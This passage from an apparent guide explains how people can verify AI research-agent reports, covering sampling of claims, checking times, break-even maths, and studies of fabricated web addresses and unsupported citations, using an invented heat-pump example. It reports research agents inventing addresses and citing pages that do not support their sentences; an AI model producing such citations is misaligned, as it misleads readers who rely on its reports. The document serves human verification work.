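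The averages give an estimate of *w*, the share of wrong answers that people accepted. If *c* is the share of correct answers they accepted, total acceptance is 0.7*c* + 0.3*w* and overall accuracy is 0.7*c* + 0.3(1 − *w*). Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.6*w* − 0.3. For the explanation group the difference is 86.5 − 80.8 = 5.7 percentage points, so *w* is about 0.6. These people accepted nearly all the correct answers and also about 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Irons and colleagues compared the groups directly and confirmed that this one was significantly worse at detecting errors than either of the others.

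The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that had produced the answers, but not their stated confidence in their own judgements. That confidence was about 4 out of 5 in every group, so the participants who missed the most errors felt as sure as everyone else.

The passages were the better aid. They cut the time by more than a quarter without significantly reducing accuracy, although they made people somewhat too cautious. By the same calculation, people who were given the passages rejected about 16 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 9 per cent for those who read the whole article. Neither aid made people significantly more accurate overall than the article did.

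The explanations may have done more harm than necessary. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, while the participants expected another AI to check it. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations that argued both for and against a claim reduced overreliance without eliminating it, and evidence that first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", lower trust and raise accuracy. A research report that stated its uncertainty might have a similar effect, but nobody tested one in these experiments.

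It is less certain that asking another AI system helps. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate. But individuals were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more of these sources than usual, so the difference may come from the kind of person who seeks a second opinion.

The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study hovered over references more often than they clicked, so a tool that showed the supporting passage when readers hovered might reach those who would never open the page. This would probably work best for simple facts. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the choice of aid made no significant difference to accuracy on short answers such as a study's location. On lists and summaries, readers with the whole article did significantly better than those with an AI explanation. They also did somewhat better than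 those with passages, though that difference could be chance. Sentences in research reports are mostly of this harder kind, and a passage chosen for its similarity to the report's sentence may leave out the qualifier that the agent dropped.

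## Choosing which claims to check and how many

Few people have time to check every sentence of a long report, and those who check only what sounds wrong will miss plausible errors. A better procedure is to write down the decision that the report will inform, list the claims that could change it, and check all of them, then check a random sample of the rest.

### Decisive claims

The example from here on is an invented report. A landlord who owns 40 rental houses in Sacramento asks a research agent whether to replace their gas furnaces with heat pumps this year. The agent's report contains 200 factual sentences and cites 60 web pages.

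A decisive claim is one that, if false, would change the report's conclusion or the decision based on it. Before reading the report, the landlord writes, "Order the heat pumps if the cost per house after rebates is under $12,000." The report gives an installation cost of $14,000 and a rebate of $3,000, for a net cost of $11,000. The size of the rebate is decisive because a rebate of $2,000 or less would bring the net cost to at least $12,000. The claims that rented houses qualify and that the programme is still open are also decisive, but the year the programme began is not. She finds 12 decisive claims, which leaves 188 other sentences.

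*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well people and programs check research reports, ranks claims on a five-point scale that can help in choosing which ones to check. The top rank is the "backbone claim", whose removal would break the report's logic. It often appears in the title or conclusion and comes up several times. But the scale measures importance to the report's argument, which may differ from importance to the reader. For example, a report written for homeowners might mention only in passing that the programme excludes rented houses, though this would settle whether a landlord's rented house is eligible.

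Some claims are decisive only in combination, such as the figures behind a decisive total. If the report understates five small costs by $300 each, no single mistake matters much, but correcting all five raises the net cost by $1,500, to $12,500.

### Why the rest needs a random sample

Suppose three of the report's errors look odd and seven look ordinary. A reader who checks the 20 oddest sentences will probably find the three odd errors and miss the other seven, and may then believe there are no more. In a random sample, every sentence is equally likely to be checked, however plausible it looks.

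Checking suspicious sentences is still worthwhile, but the results can't show how many errors remain. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) looked for invented references among 741,656 citations in papers from six conferences on language technology. Checking them all by hand was impractical, so the researchers checked only those that looked suspicious. They present their count as a lower bound because the references they didn't check by hand could also include invented ones.

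To draw a random sample, the landlord numbers the 188 sentences and has a spreadsheet put the numbers in random order. She then works down the list without skipping sentences that look tedious. If she runs out of time, the sentences she has checked are still a random sample, whereas if she had started on page one, she might have checked mostly the introduction. In their pilot work, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people concentrated well on the first several claims and did worse as the session went on, which is a good reason to check the decisive claims first.

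### What a sample finds

Suppose that 10 of the 188 sentences are wrong and the landlord checks 20. The chance that the first sentence she draws is correct is 178/188. If it is, 177 of the remaining 187 are correct, so the chance for the second is 177/187, and so on down to 159/169 for the twentieth. Multiplying the twenty fractions gives 0.32, the chance that she finds no error, so she has a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one. If she checks 60 sentences, that chance rises to 98 per cent.

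If only one sentence is wrong, the chance that she finds it is simply the share of sentences that she checks.

| Sentences sampled, of 188 | Chance of finding at least one of 10 errors | Chance of finding a single error | Errors left unfound, on average, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 68% | 11% | 8.9 |
| 60 | 98% | 32% | 6.8 |
| 120 | over 99.9% | 64% | 3.6 |

A sample of 60 is therefore very likely to reveal that the report has errors, but it leaves most of them in place.

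These figures also assume that the landlord recognises every error she looks at. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who had the whole source article accepted about 26 per cent of the wrong answers. If she missed errors at that rate, her chance of catching at least one of ten would fall from 68 to 57 per cent with a sample of 20, and from 98 to 94 per cent with a sample of 60.

The column for a single error shows why the landlord never relies on sampling to check decisive claims. Suppose the report's only error is its claim that rented houses qualify. If she checked 60 of the 200 sentences at random, she would have a 30 per cent chance of including that one, and she would have to check 190 for a 95 per cent chance. Missing it could lead her to order 40 heat pumps expecting a rebate she can't get. Sampling is enough for background sentences, because one mistake there does little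 harm and she only needs to know roughly how many there are.

### After a clean sample

If the landlord checks *n* randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence.

The rule comes from the chance that all *n* checks come out clean, which is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ if a share *p* of the sentences is wrong. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*. A report with an error rate above 3/*n* would produce a clean sample less than one time in twenty.

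Twenty checks that find no errors put the error rate below about 15 per cent, which still allows 28 wrong sentences among the 188. Sixty put it below 5 per cent, or about nine sentences. The rule slightly overestimates both limits because it ignores that the sample covers a good part of the report. An exact calculation gives limits of 24 wrong sentences for twenty checks and seven for sixty.

The limit applies only to the report the sample came from. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues treat whole reports as the independent units in their statistics, because claims in the same report are correlated. Sixty sentences that passed the check in the heat-pump report are weak evidence about the next report from the same agent.

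### After a sample with errors

When the landlord finds an error, she first checks the other sentences that rely on the same page, since they may share the mistake. There are usually only a few. The invented report has about three sentences for each source page, and *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found a similar pattern in five reports from a tool for searching scientific literature, where each cited paper had two to four in-text citations on average. These extra checks help her correct the report, but she leaves them out of the error rate because she didn't choose those sentences at random.

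If the sample of 60 contains three errors, the best estimate of the error rate is 5 per cent, so the 128 sentences she hasn't checked probably contain about six more. To get an upper limit on the rate, she replaces the 3 in 3/*n* with about 4.7 for one error, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. With three errors in 60, the upper limit is about 13 per cent.

A checker who finds an error in her sample can enlarge the sample, repair the report or reject it. It helps to set a tolerable error rate beforehand, say 5 per cent for background sentences. One error in 20 checks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 24 per cent, so it doesn't show whether the report meets that limit. She should check another 40 claims and count all 60 together. If she instead discarded the first 20 and kept drawing new samples until one had no errors, that sample would not be evidence of a low error rate.

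The landlord can repair the report when the errors have a common cause. If all three come from one outdated page, she can find every sentence that depends on it. Correcting only those three sentences would leave about six other errors in the report. If the errors have nothing in common, she can find the rest only by checking everything, and rejecting the report may take less work. I would also reject a report in which several of the 12 decisive claims failed, even if she could correct each one, because the conclusion depends on them.

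### Sampling some sentences more heavily

Figures and eligibility rules are probably more error-prone than general background, and mistakes in them do more harm. A checker can account for this with a stratified sample, dividing the sentences into groups (strata) and drawing a random sample from each, with more taken from the groups that matter most.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues used their importance scale to set quotas for the sample. In their example, 40 per cent of the sample comes from backbone claims, 35 per cent from the next level, 20 per cent from the middle and 5 per cent from minor context. Within each level, they made a claim more likely to be selected if an automated checker had marked it as doubtful. The draw was still random, so claims that the checker had passed could also be selected.

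The error rate from a stratified sample has to be weighted by the size of each group. Suppose 60 of the landlord's 188 sentences contain figures, and she checks 40 of those and 20 of the other 128. She finds four errors in the sentences with figures and none in the rest. The raw rate is 4 in 60, or 6.7 per cent, which is too high because she checked a larger share of the sentences with figures. The estimated error rate is 10 per cent for the 60 sentences with figures, or six errors, and zero for the other 128. That gives six errors in 188 sentences, or 3.2 per cent.

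### How long checking takes

If each claim takes six minutes to check, checking all 200 sentences takes 20 hours, while checking the 12 decisive claims and a sample of 60 others takes 7 hours 12 minutes.

Published checking times vary widely. Annotators for *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022), a project on Czech fact-checking data, took an average of 65 seconds to judge a claim against articles that the software offered them. For *FEVEROUS* (2021), where annotators had to find the evidence in Wikipedia themselves, the average was 165 seconds. In software security, participants in *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) took a median of 3.5 minutes to decide whether a warning about a security flaw was right, not counting time spent filling in forms.

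Specialist reports take far longer to check. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues say that a single hard claim can take hours. Their experts spent more than 400 hours producing a test set of 621 claims, or about 39 minutes a claim. That figure includes writing research questions and returning to the same claims over several rounds, so a single check took less time on average.

None of these studies timed someone checking an ordinary business report against its cited pages, so six minutes per check is an assumption. The landlord's 72 checks would take 3.3 hours at the *FEVEROUS* rate and 47 hours at 39 minutes each. She also can't infer the checking time from the difficulty of the original question. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), how long people expected a task to take them had almost no correlation with how long they took to review an agent's answer. Timing the first ten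 checks and scaling up to all 72 would give her a safer estimate.

Selected passages saved time in Irons and colleagues' experiment, but providing evidence doesn't always make checking faster. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), every kind of assistance slowed fact-checkers down, and plain search results slowed them most, perhaps because the fact-checkers read them.

### When delegating still pays

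A report that takes ten minutes to generate and seven hours to check may still be a bargain, depending on how long the research would take by hand and what a missed error costs. Delegating pays when

*H* > *S* + *V* + *R* + *m* × *c*

where *H* is the hours that the research takes by hand, *S* the hours spent instructing the agent, *V* the hours of checking and *R* the hours of repair. The last term is the expected cost of missed errors, with *m* the number of extra serious errors per report that get through, compared with research by hand, and *c* the cost of each in hours.

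In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) suggests calculating how much harm an error must do before the tool stops being worth using, so that readers can compare that figure with their own stakes. Suppose the landlord's research would take 40 hours by hand. With the agent she spends one hour on instructions, about seven on checking and two on repairs, which saves 30 hours. If six additional serious errors get through per hundred reports compared with research by hand, the break-even point is 30/0.06, or 500 hours per error. Delegating is worthwhile if an error takes her less time than that to put right.

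The same method shows whether to check more. Checking all 200 sentences takes about 13 extra hours. If this cuts the extra errors from six per hundred reports to one, it is worth doing whenever an error does harm equal to more than 13/0.05, or 260, hours of work. But if the research would take only 15 hours by hand, a full check makes delegating slower than doing the research yourself, even ignoring errors. The error rates here are invented, and real ones are the hardest numbers to obtain in practice.

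Lijo applies the method to an experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. On a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in its use took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 per cent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so using the AI saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. GPT-4 is old, but newer models can produce the same trade-off on harder tasks.

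Measurements on whole tasks suggest that review is a large part of the work. Lijo also reworks figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an attempt. Even if the AI worked instantly and every draft passed, reviewing each one would limit the speedup to a factor of about 3.7. GPT-5's drafts beat the expert's own work 39 per cent of the time, and if the expert must redo all the others from scratch, the speedup falls to a factor of 1.12. A landlord who can correct one sentence without redoing the report will save more time than that.

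The other evidence is less direct. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) recorded 46 hours 33 minutes of work by 13 authors on a climate report written with AI help, including writing as well as checking. In that time, the references grew from 26 in an AI draft to 79, then fell to 67. In *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026), one user guessed that checking AI-filled tables would make a literature review twice as fast. Such guesses deserve caution. Lijo notes that software developers in a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, misjudged their own speed-up by about 40 percentage points.

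The formula also leaves out whom an error harms. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. If an error harms the worker less than the employer, skipping the check can be rational for the worker but bad for the employer. Small differences in how well a worker spots errors can also abruptly change which option the worker chooses. This is a theoretical result, but it gives employers a reason to specify the number of checks instead of leaving it to the worker.

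### Every reference, or a quarter of them?

In *AI-Powered Citation Auditing*, Janse van Rensburg (2025) argues against sampling references, because supervisors who check only a few in a thesis will miss fabricated ones, and an AI agent can now look up every reference in scholarly databases. His agent audited a doctoral thesis with 916 references in 90 minutes.

An audit of 24 published papers found between three and five fabricated or false references out of 1,212. When errors are this rare, checking only a sample will usually miss them. If one of a paper's 50 references is invented, checking a quarter of them finds it about one time in four.

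Janse van Rensburg's case is weaker when it comes to what the references say. The audit relies largely on titles, authors and abstracts, and he accepts that it can't detect misrepresentation too subtle to find without the full text. The time saved is also uncertain, because he compares the audit's 90 minutes with "months" of manual work that he didn't time. At six minutes each, checking 916 references by hand would take 92 hours, a little over two working weeks. He also relied on a sample himself, since people verified only some of the audit's results.

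Anyone who tries to read every source will also find that some are unavailable. In *RefVerifier*, Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) tried to retrieve the full text of 992 references from 23 scientific papers and succeeded for 57.6 per cent. The share was 86 per cent in computer science and 35 per cent in biomedicine. Research agents mostly cite open web pages, so the landlord can probably open a larger share of her report's sources. If she can't open the source for a sampled sentence, she should record the sentence as unverified. Replacing it with one whose source is easier to open would make the sample look better supported than the report is.

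In *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, Gogovi (2026) proposes matching the amount of checking to the kind of tool. In his course at Lehigh University, students check every reference that a general chatbot writes from memory, because it gets bibliographic details wrong in an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of cases. Tools such as Elicit take their facts from documents retrieved from an index of papers, so he considers a 25 per cent stratified sample sufficient for most research purposes.

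A quarter of the invented report's 188 background sentences is 47. Checking 47 at random would find at least one of ten errors 95 per cent of the time. But the strength of a clean sample depends mainly on the number of checks, not the percentage. A quarter of a 20-sentence memo is five sentences, and five clean checks can't rule out an error rate of 40 per cent. A quarter of a 2,000-sentence report is 500, which is probably more than anyone needs. Under the 25 per cent rule, the checker also has a three in four chance of missing a single false decisive claim, unless they take the decisive claims out first.

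The kind of tool is also an unreliable guide. Hirsch and colleagues found that the cited sources supported only 58.7 per cent of the claims in AI-Q's reports, even though research agents retrieve documents and so might seem to belong in Gogovi's second group. Asta searches an index of papers but labelled some of its claims "LLM memory", which means the model wrote them without a relevant passage. These labels became very rare in a second round of data collection, but any claim that has one needs to be checked individually.

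People who check less because a tool is supposed to be accurate may miss errors if that reputation is wrong. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs containing nine figures each. In one set, 30 per cent of the briefs had a wrong figure. When he told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every wrong figure. When he told it the rate was 3 per cent, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment used a single AI model and doesn't show how people would behave, although a person who believed the lower rate would have a similar reason to check less.

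The two positions are compatible for the landlord because they concern different checks. She can quickly confirm that all 60 cited pages exist, then do the slower work of comparing sentences with their sources only for the 12 decisive claims and the random sample. To justify a smaller sample next time, she would need her own record of the agent's errors. By the rule of three, showing that its error rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 checks that find no error, and these should come from many reports on similar questions. Someone buying heat pumps once will not collect that many, though a consultancy that uses the agent every week could do so within a year.

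## Checking that sources exist and support the sentences that cite them

To check a cited sentence, a reader opens the link, looks for an archived copy if the link fails, finds the passage that should support the sentence, and compares the two. Opening the link takes seconds and exposes many fabricated citations. Comparing the passage with the sentence takes longer but probably exposes more errors, because most links in research reports work.

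### From the address to the passage

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) tested investment reports from four research agents. One report stated that in February 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted commitments from Amazon about its online marketplace and closed its investigation. The sentence cited the CMA's page about the case.

The address opens, so the checker doesn't need an archived copy. The page covers the right company and investigation, and it comes from the authority that ran the investigation. If she stopped here, she would accept the sentence. She searches the page for "closed" or "commitments", because a search for "February" would miss an entry with a different date. The case timetable has an entry for 3 November, when the CMA published its decision on the commitments and closed the investigation.

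She then compares the sentence with the entry piece by piece. The commitments and the closure match, but the source contradicts the date, so she has to correct it. The entry that Haque and colleagues quote gives only a day and a month, so she has to find the year first.

Numbers, scope and qualifiers also need to be checked against the source. Suppose a sentence in the heat-pump report reads, "Landlords in Sacramento receive $3,000 for each heat pump," and the cited page reads, "Owners may be eligible for up to $3,000 for a heat pump installed by 31 December." The amount matches, but the report's sentence turns a maximum into a fixed sum, drops the deadline, and changes "owners" to "landlords", although the programme might accept only owners who live in the house. A checker who only searches the page for "$3,000" will miss these changes.

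It helps to decide beforehand how much rounding to allow. Haque and colleagues also had a language model check reports by professional analysts, with a tolerance of 1 per cent. The model flagged a report that put Johnson & Johnson's purchase of Momenta Pharmaceuticals at $6 billion, because a press release filed at the time gave $6.5 billion. That tolerance is sensible for a figure used in a calculation, but probably too strict for one given as background.

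The checker should record whether the page supports the sentence, supports part of it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it, because the repairs differ. Another agent's report put Amazon's shares outstanding at about 10.6 billion and cited an article that doesn't give the number. Haque and colleagues confirmed the figure from other evidence, so that sentence needs a new source, whereas the one about the CMA needs a new date.

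### When the address fails

A third example from the same study correctly gave the value of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys, another software company, as about $35 billion, but the address of the press release it cited returned a "404 not found" error. Haque and colleagues found no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages, and concluded that the page had never existed.

Before looking in the archive, a checker should make sure she has the whole address, with no stray bracket or full stop at the end. If the archive has copies, she should open the one saved closest to the report's date, because it may be only an error page. If it shows the source, the link is stale and she can carry on with the archived copy. If there is no copy, she can search for the title or the publisher's announcement. She should call the citation "probably fabricated" only if that search fails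 too.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) applied the archive test to 53,090 addresses from reports collected for DeepResearch Bench and 168,021 from three models' answers to ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists in 32 fields. A program requested each page and, if the request failed, looked for an archived copy. If there was none, it classified the address as fabricated, except when the error code was 403, which often means that a site refuses automated visitors.

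Across ten systems in DeepResearch Bench, between 5 and 18 per cent of addresses did not resolve, and between 3 and 13 per cent also had no archived copy. Together, these systems account for only 23,269 of the 53,090 addresses. For ExpertQA, Rao and colleagues report that 8.2 per cent of addresses did not resolve but give no fabrication rate. They took the ExpertQA addresses from the search tools' output, which can include pages that the answers never cited.

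| System | Addresses per question | Did not resolve | No archived copy either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Both research agents together | | 16.2% | 10.7% |
| Eight search-equipped models together | 3 to 24 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

Overall, research agents apparently fabricated 10.7 per cent of the addresses they gave, compared with 4.8 per cent for models that make a simple web search. The difference reflects Gemini's agent in 2025 more than research agents in general, because Gemini supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the search-equipped models as a group. A Gemini report contained about 15 apparently fabricated addresses on average, and an OpenAI report one or two.

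Rao and colleagues suspect that agents sometimes combine parts of real addresses into new ones, and that OpenAI's agent may avoid this by citing only pages it has visited. They couldn't inspect either system. About 65 per cent of the OpenAI agent's dead addresses had archived copies, so most of its failures were stale links. None of the dead addresses from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models had archived copies.

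Dead links are also more common in some fields than others. In ExpertQA, the share of dead links ranged from 5.4 per cent in business to 11.4 per cent in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 4.0 per cent in mathematics and 17.4 per cent in healthcare. Rao and colleagues suggest that healthcare organisations often move or replace their pages.

### Is the fabrication rate a minimum?

The Wayback Machine has never saved many real pages, and when one of those goes offline, Rao and colleagues' test classifies its address as fabricated. This makes their fabrication rates too high, so their own evidence doesn't support their claim that the rates are conservative lower bounds.

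They acknowledge the problem in a footnote but argue that other errors outweigh it, partly because they didn't count 403 responses as failures. When they opened a sample of these addresses in a real browser, 99.7 per cent led to working sites, though many blocked access. But if nearly all these addresses were real, not counting them as failures can't have hidden many fabricated ones.

The program also counted connection errors as failures. In the browser check, 52 per cent of 65 addresses with such errors belonged to working sites. If the archive had no copy of such a page, the test would have classified a real address as fabricated.

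Other errors make the rate too low. Some sites return a home page or an error message with a success code for any address, so an invented address can pass as live. The archive may also have saved such a page, which would make an invented address look stale. Nobody has measured whether these errors outweigh the others, so the range of 3 to 13 per cent is approximate, and the true rates could be above or below it.

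### Letting the agent check its own links

An agent can run the same test before it delivers the report. Rao and colleagues wrote urlhealth, an 83-line program that classifies a web address as live, dead with an archived copy, probably fabricated, or unknown. They gave three models the program and 435 ExpertQA questions, and let the models check and replace their citations. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

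These rates count only addresses that the program confirmed as dead. The status of another 10 to 20 per cent remained unknown, often because a site blocked the program or required payment. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown addresses from an earlier run in a real browser, 11 per cent were dead. If that holds for the corrected answers, the true share of dead links was roughly 1.5 to 3 per cent, depending on the model. The results table lists 1.8 per cent of GPT-5.1's addresses as probably fabricated, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 0.6 per cent unless the 1.8 per cent includes addresses that the model proposed and later dropped.

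The model also has to act on what the program finds. GPT-5 nano, the small model that MS-Agent uses for searching, kept proposing addresses that urlhealth had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds. Of its final addresses, 7.5 per cent were not live. Even a strong model may replace a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the sentence, and the experiment measured only whether the pages opened.

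The landlord can still use a program like this to quickly check all 60 pages that her report cites. She then needs to open only the pages it marks as dead or unknown before checking whether the sources support the sentences that cite them.

### How often the cited page supports the sentence

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 language models as research agents. A program split each report into sentences, paired them with their citations, downloaded the cited pages and checked whether the links worked. A language model then judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

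For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent of the pages were on the right topic. But the share of citations whose page supported the sentence ranged from 39 per cent for GPT-5 Mini to 77 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5.4, every link worked and 94 per cent of the pages were relevant, but only 48 per cent of the citations passed the support test. A reader who clicked a few links in such a report just to check that they led to relevant pages would find almost nothing wrong.

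Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, meaning searches and page visits, that two of the models could make.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: citations supported | Claude Opus 4.6: citations supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls. At every depth, at least 92 per cent of links worked and at least 92 per cent of pages were relevant. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model combining many sources mixes up which claim came from which. This explanation is plausible and fits the errors in merging notes that Hirsch and colleagues traced, but the experiment didn't test it.

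### How much weight the PwC figures can bear

A citation fails if the page contradicts the sentence, if the page doesn't mention the fact, or if the judge is uncertain. A support rate of 48 per cent therefore doesn't mean that the other 52 per cent of the sentences are false. The sentence about Amazon's shares, for example, is true but would fail this test.

The judge may also have missed supporting passages. For the relevance test, the program cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, about two printed pages. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether it did the same for the support test. If it did, the judge would have treated a figure in the middle of a long PDF as absent, and this would have happened more often if deeper searches led to longer documents.

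Pairing sentences with citations by rule causes further failures. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model wrote without a source. It also judges each citation separately. If a report states the net cost of a heat pump and cites one page for the price and another for the rebate, both citations fail because neither page alone supports the whole sentence. An agent that searches more may write more such sentences, which would lower its score even if it made no more errors.

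Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often it agreed with people or how many citations they tested at each search depth. The number at two calls may have been very small, since 11 supported citations out of 14 would give 78.6 per cent, and 4 out of 5 would give 80 per cent. The number of questions is also uncertain, because they mention 130, but the models' success rates, such as 83.3 and 96.7 per cent, fit 30 and not 130.

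PwC's researchers tested the models in an agent they built themselves, which they told how to format citations and how much to search. The same model might do better or worse in ChatGPT's or Gemini's research product, because the product's designers may have trained the model for the task or added a step that checks citations.

Despite all these objections, the gap is so large that working, relevant links probably do often fail to support the sentences that cite them. The exact rates are probably unreliable. It is even less certain that deeper search causes worse citations, but the consistent decline for both models is a reason not to assume that a longer run is safer.

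### When a different source supports the sentence

A sentence can cite the wrong page even though another page in the report's list supports it. To identify such cases, *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, uses two matrices, each with a row for every sentence and a column for every source. A cell in the citation matrix is 1 if the sentence cites the source, and a cell in the support matrix is 1 if the source supports the sentence. All other cells are 0.

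The table below combines both matrices for three sentences from the landlord's report and three pages in its source list.

| Sentence | Page A | Page B | Page C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rebate is $3,000 per house. | Cited, supports | | Supports, but not cited |
| Rented houses qualify. | | Cited, doesn't support | |
| The programme is open until December. | | Cited, doesn't support | Cited, supports |

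Two of the four citations lead to a page that supports the sentence citing it. Citation accuracy is the number of correct citations divided by all citations, here 2/4, or 50 per cent. Citation thoroughness is the number of correct citations divided by the number of cases in which a listed source supports a sentence. There are three such cases (A and C for the rebate, C for the deadline), so thoroughness is 2/3, or 67 per cent. No listed page supports the claim that rented houses qualify, so the share of unsupported sentences is 1/3.

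Half of the citations are wrong, but two of the three sentences have a good source. So when a cited page doesn't support its sentence, the landlord should check the report's other sources on the same subject before she marks the sentence as unsupported. In this example, that check would not find support for the claim about rented houses, which is the decisive one.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to public search and research products and report results as of 27 August 2025. GPT-5 judged whether sources supported the sentences that cited them, and it also powered the best-scoring research agent. On 100 checks, its judgements correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators.

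| Research agent | Citation accuracy | Sentences no listed source supports | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |

The paper summarises citation accuracy as ranging from 40 to 80 per cent across systems. The lower figure could come from YouChat's separate ARI agent, at 39 per cent, or from Gemini, whose accuracy is 40.3 per cent in the text but 50.3 per cent in the table.

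The rates of unsupported sentences look less reliable. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues calculate them only for sentences relevant to the question, so the rates shouldn't depend directly on how many sentences are relevant. Yet for three of the seven systems in their table, the percentage of unsupported sentences is exactly 100 minus the percentage of relevant ones. Perplexity's figures are also hard to reconcile. A typical answer had 30 sentences and about six citations. At 58 per cent accuracy, three or four of those citations would be correct. If only 2.5 per cent of the relevant sentences had any support, nearly all the correct citations must be in sentences the judge considered irrelevant.

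The last column comes from 168 debate questions, many of them leading, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. An answer counted as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. Every agent in the table gave one-sided answers to more than half of the questions. A one-sided answer can pass a citation check with no errors, since every argument in it may have a good source.

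### Why published support rates differ

DeepResearch Bench measures the share of citations whose page supports the claim. Rao and colleagues report scores ranging from 78 per cent for OpenAI's research agent to 94 per cent for Claude with ordinary web search. These are far higher than the PwC rates, though PwC drew some of its questions from the same benchmark. Scores also vary widely between studies for products with the same name.

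| Research agent | DeepResearch Bench | Haque and colleagues, two report formats | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 86.0% and 83.0% | 79.1% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 75.6% and 81.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 69.6% and 45.0% | 50.3% |
| Grok | 83.6% | 53.2% and 40.6% | Not tested |

Part of the difference comes from pages that the evaluators couldn't use. Rao and colleagues point out that DeepResearch Bench assumes cited pages can be retrieved. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues exclude unreadable pages, about 15 per cent of the total, from the calculation. Haque and colleagues count a claim against the agent if its link is dead or too general, or leads to a page that keeps changing.

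This choice accounts for most of Gemini's poor result in the investment study. In one report format, Haque and colleagues found support for 45.0 per cent of its claims and none for 11.7 per cent, and couldn't verify the other 43.3 per cent. Excluding the unverifiable claims would raise the rate to 45.0/(45.0 + 11.7), or 79 per cent. The same calculation gives 80 per cent for the other format, and both rates are close to Gemini's 81.4 per cent in DeepResearch Bench. For Grok, it gives only 61 and 47 per cent, so Grok's reports seem to have had a real problem with support.

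Whether to count links that don't open depends on the purpose of the check. Someone measuring how well an agent reads its sources can leave them out, but someone who has to sign off a report needs to count them, because she hasn't verified the claims that cite them.

Support also varies with the kind of question. Investment reports consist mostly of figures, which are easier to get slightly wrong than descriptions. In the first of the two formats, all four agents' sources supported numerical claims less often than descriptive ones. The gap was about 5 percentage points for OpenAI's agent and 15 for Perplexity's.

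DRACO, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues (2026), uses 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity. Rao and colleagues report that the best system scored 65 per cent for citation quality. DRACO's graders use rubrics that include penalties, especially for medicine and law, so this score isn't necessarily the share of citations that hold up, and it isn't directly comparable to the 78 to 94 per cent from DeepResearch Bench.

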